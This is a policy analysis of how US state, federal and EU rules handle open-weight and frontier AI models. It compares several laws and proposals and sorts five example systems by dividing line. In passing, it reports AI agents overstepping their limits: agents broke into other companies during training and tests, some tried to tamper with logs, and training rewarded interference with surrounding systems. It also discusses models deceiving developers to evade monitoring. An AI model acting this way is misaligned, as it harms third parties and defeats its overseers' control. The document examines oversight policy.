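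Officials may already have changed the rule. At the August briefing, they told companies they were considering adding open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the tests. The order does not mention openness, so officials could presumably add them without a new order.

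In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner listed the choice of models among the questions outsiders could not settle.

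Keeping the hacking test itself secret is easier to defend, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell he accepted this point but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Developers can't plan for a threshold they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

### What the American review misses

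The framework, as officials described it in August 2026, exempts open models, so it would not have covered GLM-5.3 even if Z.ai had been an American company eager to cooperate. It might have covered a closed model with the same abilities, although the developer of a closed model can still patch it or cut off users after release. The exemption therefore removes the review for the models whose problems are hardest to fix after release.

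The framework would also not have covered the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. That model was closed, but OpenAI never intended to release it, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. During the review, companies must keep the submitted model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who uses it. These precautions are useful against theft and careless internal use, but they come too late to prevent accidents during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet.

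The exemption also depends on a developer's stated plans, because every model is closed before release. A company could avoid review by announcing that it will publish the weights and then not doing so. This hardly matters while the review is voluntary, but a mandatory review would need a rule for such cases, such as reviewing every model above the threshold before anybody outside the company gets access.

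### Duties only for open release

The strictest proposals would let the government decide who may publish weights. Brooks, who opposes them, writes in the AI Frontiers article that members of both parties in Congress had repeatedly proposed requiring licences for the open release of frontier models and granting them only to low-risk models. The bills would have made it a crime to upload an unlicensed model, and in some cases to download one. Some AI researchers have proposed a milder restriction, an enforced delay between closed and open releases.

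Requiring a licence to publish a model would at least apply before publication, which can't be reversed. A penalty for downloading applies only afterwards, and would mostly catch people who are easy to find, such as university researchers, while doing little about a criminal in another country. A mandatory delay before publication gives defenders time, but somebody has to decide how long it lasts. If the delay binds only American developers, people can still download an equally capable Chinese model in the meantime.

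A less drastic law could require every developer that plans to publish a powerful model to test it first with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* notes that OpenAI also delayed that model's release for safety reasons, but relied on its own framework with no external oversight. Failing the test would be strong evidence against publishing the weights, though passing would not prove the model safe, because someone may later find a better way to modify it.

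In a staged release, people first use the model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch for misuse and repair weak safeguards. But the developer learns little about what people will do once they can retrain the model on their own machines, so it also needs to test the model without safeguards. It must also be prepared to withhold the weights. If it will publish them on a promised date whatever happens, the stages only give defenders advance notice.

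### Duties on hosts

Other proposals put duties on the companies that distribute or run open models. Stout argues that whoever provides access is often best placed to stop misuse at low cost, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Stout is mainly concerned with closed developers, but the argument also applies to businesses that sell access to Kimi K3. Rules for these businesses would cover most of the model's users, but not a well-funded attacker who runs it on their own chips.

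Operators of sites that only offer downloads see much less, because they don't know what happens to a file after someone downloads it, but they can inspect the file itself. *Beyond the Binary* describes Guardian, a tool that works with Hugging Face and checks for problems such as hidden backdoors and malicious code. It has found security flaws in thousands of open models. These checks protect people who download a model, but not anyone they might use it to harm. An operator could also refuse to list a powerful model without a test report. The developer might then publish the file elsewhere, but would lose some of the audience that makes publishing worthwhile.

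In 2025 the Trump administration considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. No host can honestly guarantee the security of a model it did not train, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models. The plan also divided models by country, since hosts of an American model with the same flaws would not have faced this liability.

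### Tiers in place of a yes or no

*Beyond the Binary* offers the most developed alternative to treating all open release alike. It would make access depend on what tests reveal about a model, with roughly three levels:

1. Most models remain free for anyone to download.
2. If a frontier model exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, only approved researchers may download it. The paper borrows this from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check who is asking and how they will protect the data.
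3. Other researchers and developers can experiment with a risky model in a sandbox, where they can use it without getting the weights.

Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open access, and *Beyond the Binary* accepts that most of the world might then have to go without them. It also concedes that these arrangements need continuing money and staff, which it says developers should provide.

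AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. The paper makes a persuasive case for common standards by comparing two companies. In 2025, Anthropic treated its Opus 4 model as potentially high-risk for help with weapons, while DeepSeek placed minimal constraints on its release of an updated R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so one model may have been more dangerous than the other. Without a shared test, nobody could tell, and each company followed its own judgement.

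The second level is the weakest part, because an approved researcher can still leak the weights, and so can anyone who breaks into the researcher's computer. UK Biobank faces a similar risk with personal data, but a stolen copy of a frontier model could help criminals attack people who have nothing to do with the research. The sandbox avoids this risk because its operator keeps the weights. The model is therefore closed in practice, though researchers get unusually generous access.

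Under this scheme, somebody would have had to test GLM-5.3 before August, decide whether it exceeded a threshold for hacking ability, and persuade or compel Z.ai to limit the download. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could set common standards, but those institutes have different priorities and cannot give orders to a company in Beijing. Z.ai's own two-week delay was the closest anyone came to a staged release.

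## Laws and policies that require transparency, review and security

Other laws give open and closed developers the same duties. California and New York mainly require disclosure. The European Union's Code of Practice adds security and outside testing, and the main bill before the US Congress would require licensed outsiders to assess the largest developers. All four cover developers based on computing power, money or both, and none exempts a powerful model because its weights are public.

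| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Independent review | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Public safety plan and model reports; incidents within 15 days | Optional, but large developers must say how far they used it | Large developers must describe how they guard unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53; incidents within 72 hours | Not required | Similar to SB 53 |
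| EU Code of Practice | Fines possible since August 2026 | Reports mainly to the authorities; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Required, with exceptions | Must stop outside criminals and insiders |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Similar to SB 53; incidents within 72 hours | Yearly audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | Similar to SB 53, but regulators would set minimum requirements |

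### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, imposes duties on anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

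| Duty | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | All frontier developers | By the day of release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part | Large developers | By the day of release |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review yearly; explain material changes within 30 days |
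| Send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The framework required by SB 53 is a company's plan for preventing catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company must follow the plan it publishes, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. But the company also decides how demanding those promises are, so a developer with a weak plan can still comply fully.

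Developers that redact what they publish have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets into, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. One of the catastrophes in the law's definition happens.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
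4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer of the most capable model in California would therefore not have to report the theft of its weights under this law until somebody was hurt. The definitions also explain AEI's view that the July break-in at Hugging Face would not have triggered a report. The break-in injured nobody, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident is the closest match, because some agents tried to tamper with logs, but OpenAI could have argued that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

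The quarterly summaries are more useful here because they cover models that a company uses only internally. The state would not have learned of the break-in from them as it happened, but it could have learned whether OpenAI had considered that kind of accident.

### Whistleblowers and fines in California

An employee whose job involves managing the risk of these incidents may report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report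 monthly updates on their response.

This protection seems too narrow. An engineer who notices strange behaviour during an ordinary training run may be the first to know about a danger, but the protection may not cover their job. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer when reporting a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous without breaking any law.

Only the attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report faces no fine under the law. For even the smallest of the large developers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of up to $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

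### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the original imposed broad duties without being specific enough. The amendments bring the Act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that revenue now determines which developers count as large, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the threshold as $500 million, the same as in California.

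New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Even a report made within 72 hours would come too late to stop an attack like the July break-in, but it could help other companies look for the same intruder.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write detailed rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will share enforcement with the state attorney general and can accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of New York's. These powers make the Act easier to update than California's SB 53. Only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions, although a state agency must recommend updates every year.

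The Act is weaker in other respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, and lowered the fines. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, after the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

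### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns them into detailed steps. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to find its own way to prove that it does.

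The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company has to assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It then explains this judgement in a report to the Commission's AI Office. SB 53 does not require a company to judge the risks acceptable before release, so a Californian company could publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed this.

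Most of the information goes to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at best. This makes it easier for companies to be frank about security, but outsiders have less to check. SB 53 gives the public more information by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A serious breach must be reported even if it injures nobody, so the July break-in fits the Code's reporting rules better than SB 53's. However, the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the research model that caused most of the trouble.

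The Code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators. A company can skip them if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The AI Act lets the Commission run its own tests on a model and demand access to it, including its source code.

The Code requires companies to protect a model's weights against at least outside criminals and insiders, roughly the attackers in RAND's third level. This duty ends when a company publishes the weights, but the Code also requires safeguards that suit how the company releases the model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Training a dangerous model to refuse would hardly be enough if its weights were public, so the company would need to keep the dangerous abilities out of the model or keep the weights private. The Code mentions withholding the weights at first as one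 possible safeguard.

### One model released in two ways

Suppose a company that has signed the Code and has $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In March it starts selling API access to the model in California and the EU. In September it publishes the unchanged weights and lets anyone modify them.

In March, the company has to publish a transparency report under SB 53, with summaries of its risk assessments. Under the Code, it has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, arrange outside tests unless an exception applies, and report to the AI Office. It must guard the weights under the Code, and under SB 53 it must follow the security practices in its framework. In September some of these duties change:

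| Duty | SB 53 in September | The Code in September |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the model | Probably no new report | Update the report before publishing the weights |
| Assess the risks again | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Yes, taking into account that people can modify the model |
| Maintain safeguards | As the framework promises | They must suit a public release and resist fine-tuning |
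| Guard these weights | Ends | Ends |
| Allow outside testing | Still optional | Still required, but evaluators can download the model |
| Report incidents | Continues, but the company sees less | Continues, but the company sees less |
| Assess internal use and protect whistleblowers | No change | No change |

The answer for SB 53 in the first row depends on two definitions. "Deploy" means to make a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and the company already made the model available for use in March. The law requires another report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The September model is neither, because its weights are the same. Even if allowing people to copy the model counted as a separate deployment, the model still wouldn't be new. A cautious company would publish an update anyway, because its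 March report would describe restrictions that no longer apply.

If the company had published the weights in March, its first report would have had to cover that release. Publishing them later has the advantages of a staged release, but under SB 53 it may lead to less disclosure when the weights are published, which is the only step that can't be reversed.

The Code does not list every such change, but publishing the weights would almost certainly require an updated report. A judgement in March that the risks were acceptable would have relied partly on the company's ability to filter requests and cut off customers, and the company can do neither when people run their own copies of the model.

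Neither SB 53 nor the European rules do much about a person who downloads the weights in September and removes the safeguards. That person would be a frontier developer under SB 53 only if they used more than 10^26 operations, and they would rarely reach the European threshold for people who modify a model.

### Auditors and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would settle the question about the September release. It gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so the developer would have to publish a new report with its risk assessments. The sponsors, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the bill in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current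 term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The duties increase with a developer's size:

- All developers of models above 10^26 operations would publish model reports, and report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred.
- Large developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
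- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them at least every six months.

The audit requirement would not cover a secretive laboratory that spent billions but sold almost nothing, even though the bill is about danger. Each violation could be fined up to $1 million for each day it continued.

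The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, which auditors can already do. The licensed assessors must judge whether the framework is good enough, which is much harder. Under the bill, that means enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. As Cotra argues, there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. The bill partly avoids this problem by having licence applicants propose their own methods, which officials would have to approve.

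Assessors would have considerably better terms than METR's at OpenAI. Companies would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Assessors would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, and would have to describe any limits on their access. Officials could challenge excessive redactions in the public version. An assessor could lose its licence if it approved protections that proved inadequate. The company would still pick and pay its assessor, though the licensing rules must ensure that assessors are independent of the industry.

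The bill also removes the requirement of death or injury for two kinds of incident, so any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights would count. If OpenAI's research model met the computing threshold, the company would probably have had to report the July break-in. It might even have had to report earlier that month, when someone took administrator-level control of its shared internal service.

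If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. Few other rules would let a government stop a dangerous test inside a company.

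An order would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else with a copy of published weights could ignore it, so such orders would be most useful before a model is released.

Some of the objections predate the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill blocks a narrower set of state rules, on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks, but has no end date. Scott Peters, another sponsor, defended uniform national standards over a patchwork of fifty state laws in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. His argument is good if the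 national rules are at least as strong as the state laws, and in most respects these would be.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the June draft who feared that its audits could expose trade secrets. The July bill lets companies require auditors to work on their premises, keep what they see confidential and take no copies. This should resolve most of the concern about trade secrets, but not about the cost of the audits.

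### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluations and override state laws on frontier AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

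*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This is a serious weakness because companies could choose any evaluator and would have an incentive to choose an undemanding one. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules as AI improved.

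The draft would also make it difficult to stop a release. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold for doing so as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That is close to the level in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. As Hashim explains, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

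Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies". There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because officials could use a vague claim of danger to punish a company they disliked. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could usually challenge an order in court only once it was final, so a mistaken or malicious provisional order could delay the company for weeks. But a delay of a few weeks is easier to repair than the release of dangerous weights. A short emergency order followed by a full court hearing would protect against both wrongful orders and dangerous releases better than requiring the government to win in court first.

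Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in company security, containment failures, and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports this promise.

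### OpenAI's proposals on security

Days after that leak, on 21 October, OpenAI published its own proposals for security rules. The rules would bind OpenAI itself, whose agents had broken into another company three months earlier. OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers, companies that host and run models, businesses that offer AI products, and users.

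This division of responsibility suits open-weight models better than a permanent duty to guard the weights. The developer would have to secure its computers before release, and a company renting out the published model would have to secure its own service. Nobody would be responsible for copies on machines they cannot reach. Users are the weak point, because criminals will ignore the duty. Spreading responsibility this widely also suits OpenAI, because it makes customers and hosts answer for failures that might otherwise be the developer's responsibility alone.

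OpenAI argues that defenders have a limited time to benefit from AI before attackers catch up, so it also wants governments to help defenders get advanced models and to deal with older problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. Those measures would help against attackers whatever kind of model they use. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had proposed basing national rules on the common elements of existing state safety laws and making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Stronger public testers would give regulators an alternative to evaluators whom the companies pay.

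### Compliance so far

Companies can meet part of the Californian and European rules with a single document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety and security framework under the Code. It covers the same four dangers as the Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under the law, so promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce.

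Outsiders cannot yet use official figures to judge how well SB 53 works. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only aggregated, anonymous information, so the public may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which companies had them.

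## Other dividing lines and five systems sorted by each

California, New York and the EU use computing power, company size or both to decide whom their AI laws cover. In Washington, much of the argument in 2026 was about whether a model came from China. Others would classify models by what they can do, and Dario Amodei made the best-known case for this in July.

### Capability

The mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in Anthropic's July statement would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Amodei doubts that open weights, which give everyone access to powerful models, help defenders more than attackers. Biology worries him most because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. But he would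 leave the question to testing instead of writing his own guess into law.

Tests can settle only part of that disagreement. They can measure how much a model helps someone make a virus, but not how fast a country can produce and distribute a vaccine.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* applies the same idea to trade. Any model, American or Chinese, could enter the US market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. The article says that China already screens every public AI model before release, including foreign ones, although it screens for forbidden content. An American agency has also done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, so testing Chinese open models is feasible. Under the article's proposal, the government could withdraw a model from the market if later tests found a flaw, though for K3 this would only stop American companies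 from selling access. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

A capability rule also needs a threshold, and a model's score depends on how testers run it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. Suppose a law covers models that complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that completes 40% on a $100 budget and 60% on a $1,000 budget would be exempt or covered depending on how much the testers spend. A regulator could fix the budget in advance, but a well-funded attacker could exceed it.

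Critics suspect the motives of the companies that want more testing. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fears safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Exempting weak models would not help a company like Moonshot, whose low prices and closeness to the frontier make it the kind of competitor the leading laboratories have most reason to fear.

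### Computing power

The laws in California and New York count training operations instead of measuring ability, and both start at 10^26. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer operations than that, including some that set new records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

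In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might not need a large cluster. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. If they did, California's law still covers Anthropic, but the company probably does not have to report on its models below the limit.

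Nesov guesses that the first Fable model took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods get the same result with a third as many. An equally capable model would then take 10^26, right at the limit. Anthropic has asked since June for a limit of 10^25 for large developers. Two more threefold improvements would bring such a model down to 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and a third would take it below even the proposed limit. The numbers are guesswork, but any fixed limit will fall behind in this way if algorithms keep improving. Bommasani and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2025, when they advised lawmakers to plan for replacing a measure as well as updating its value.

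Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a replacement in November. He wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Its advantage is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which some of the dangerous behaviour may arise.

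Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports using pretraining loss as a research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model had 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look higher at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

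Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. This worry seems realistic after July, since OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for interfering with the systems around them. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research it does by itself. Apart from loss, these criteria mostly draw the line by capability again.

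### Company

A rule for large developers can cover everything a company does, including work on models it never releases. Anthropic's December figures, for example, included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and that Anthropic's staff were already using it. A law that applies on the day of release would not cover that model, and a law based on computing power might not either.

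Internal use has caused harm at more than one company. Gioino reports that Claude models broke into three companies during Anthropic's own tests, while the monitoring that protects public versions was switched off. OpenAI's agents turned out to have breached a second company besides Hugging Face, and in September OpenAI disclosed another escape.

A company's size is easy to check from its accounts, and large companies can afford reviewers. But size is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is. A small laboratory could train a dangerous one, and this gets easier as the computing needed falls.

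### Country

Kimi K3 revived older plans against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies. Security agencies had considered an official warning about such laboratories, and the department had drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials stopped all three measures because they feared that regulation would slow innovation, but some of those officials had left by July. One source expected procurement rules and public pressure on American companies instead of an outright ban.

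Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as defending open models while accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's technology. Moonshot denies this, and Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 much. Just Security argues that a company with evidence of such copying can take a case to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. A case would target the company that did the copying, while a country ban would also hit Chinese developers who copied nothing.

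Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce once weights are public. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, but people in the United States can still download its GLM models.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China made a fuller case for treating Chinese models differently. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, despite a warning from Congress in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think a model is harder to remove because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose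 its origin.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the committees' figures. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and customers, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

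The committees also warn that ordinary tests may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. This is the best argument for considering a developer's country. If a government can order a developer to hide a flaw that testers can't find, the developer's country is evidence of a risk that capability tests would miss. The country matters most where a hidden flaw could do the most damage. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations that mostly follow this logic, such as barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing them systematically, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Dishonest suppliers could leave a renamed model off that list, but most businesses would probably comply.

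A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its risk of misuse. The House report cites break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A US ban on business use would not have stopped that attacker. Amodei similarly says that people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* attributes the alarm over K3 and similar models to their coding ability, open weights, low price and lack of safeguards, four traits that an American model could also have.

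In *玉渊谭天丨模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026), published on 28 July, the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻 argues that the real divide is between blanket blocking and graded governance, and that a model's abilities and risks matter more than its country of origin. It cites people in the industry who would leave basic abilities open, limit access to some frontier ones, and require safety tests and access controls for the most dangerous. Developers would assess dangerous abilities before release, and somebody would handle flaws, incidents and modified versions afterwards.

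On testing, the commentary's position is surprisingly close to that of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom it presents as an opponent of open models. China benefits if other countries stop sorting models by origin. The commentary gives no threshold and names no authority that could hold a model back. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a few weeks later with weak safeguards. Beijing may yet restrict access by country itself. The House report says it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

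### Five systems

A dividing line is easier to judge with a definite duty attached to it. For this comparison, assume three laws:

- The openness law requires anyone who plans to publish weights to test the model first with its safeguards removed, and to withhold the weights if it fails.
- The conduct law requires every developer to disclose its tests and incidents, admit independent reviewers, guard unreleased weights and contain its agents, starting during training.
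- The capability law is Amodei's, and requires outside tests of every model above a danger threshold before release.

All three are fairly strict versions. An openness law that exempted open models from testing, as the White House framework did in August, would do much worse in this comparison.

| System | Main danger | Openness law | Conduct law | Capability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, a small, fully documented open model | Errors and minor misuse | Tampering test; more than the danger needs | Disclosure and review; mostly done already | No duty; none needed |
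| Kimi K3, a near-frontier open-weight model | Misuse that nobody monitors | Tampering test; can prevent it | Disclosure, review and security before release; can warn people | Outside tests; can prevent it if testers remove the safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a closed public model with published tests | Misuse that gets past the safeguards | No duty; danger missed | Disclosure, review and security; reduces it | Outside tests; reduces it |
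| Anthropic's November model, used only inside the company | Accidents and loss of control | No duty; danger missed | Review and containment; reduces it | No duty until release; danger missed |
| A closed model whose weights are stolen | Misuse by the thief | No duty; danger missed | Guarding the weights; can prevent the theft | Outside tests, if it was up for release; can only warn people |

The openness law puts Olmo and K3 in the same group. Olmo's developer, Ai2, would have to pay for a test that would probably find little, because the model is small and far from the frontier. A capability threshold would exempt Olmo from the test. The conduct law would require documents that Ai2 has largely published already. But it should have a lighter version for small models, because otherwise university groups will have too much paperwork.

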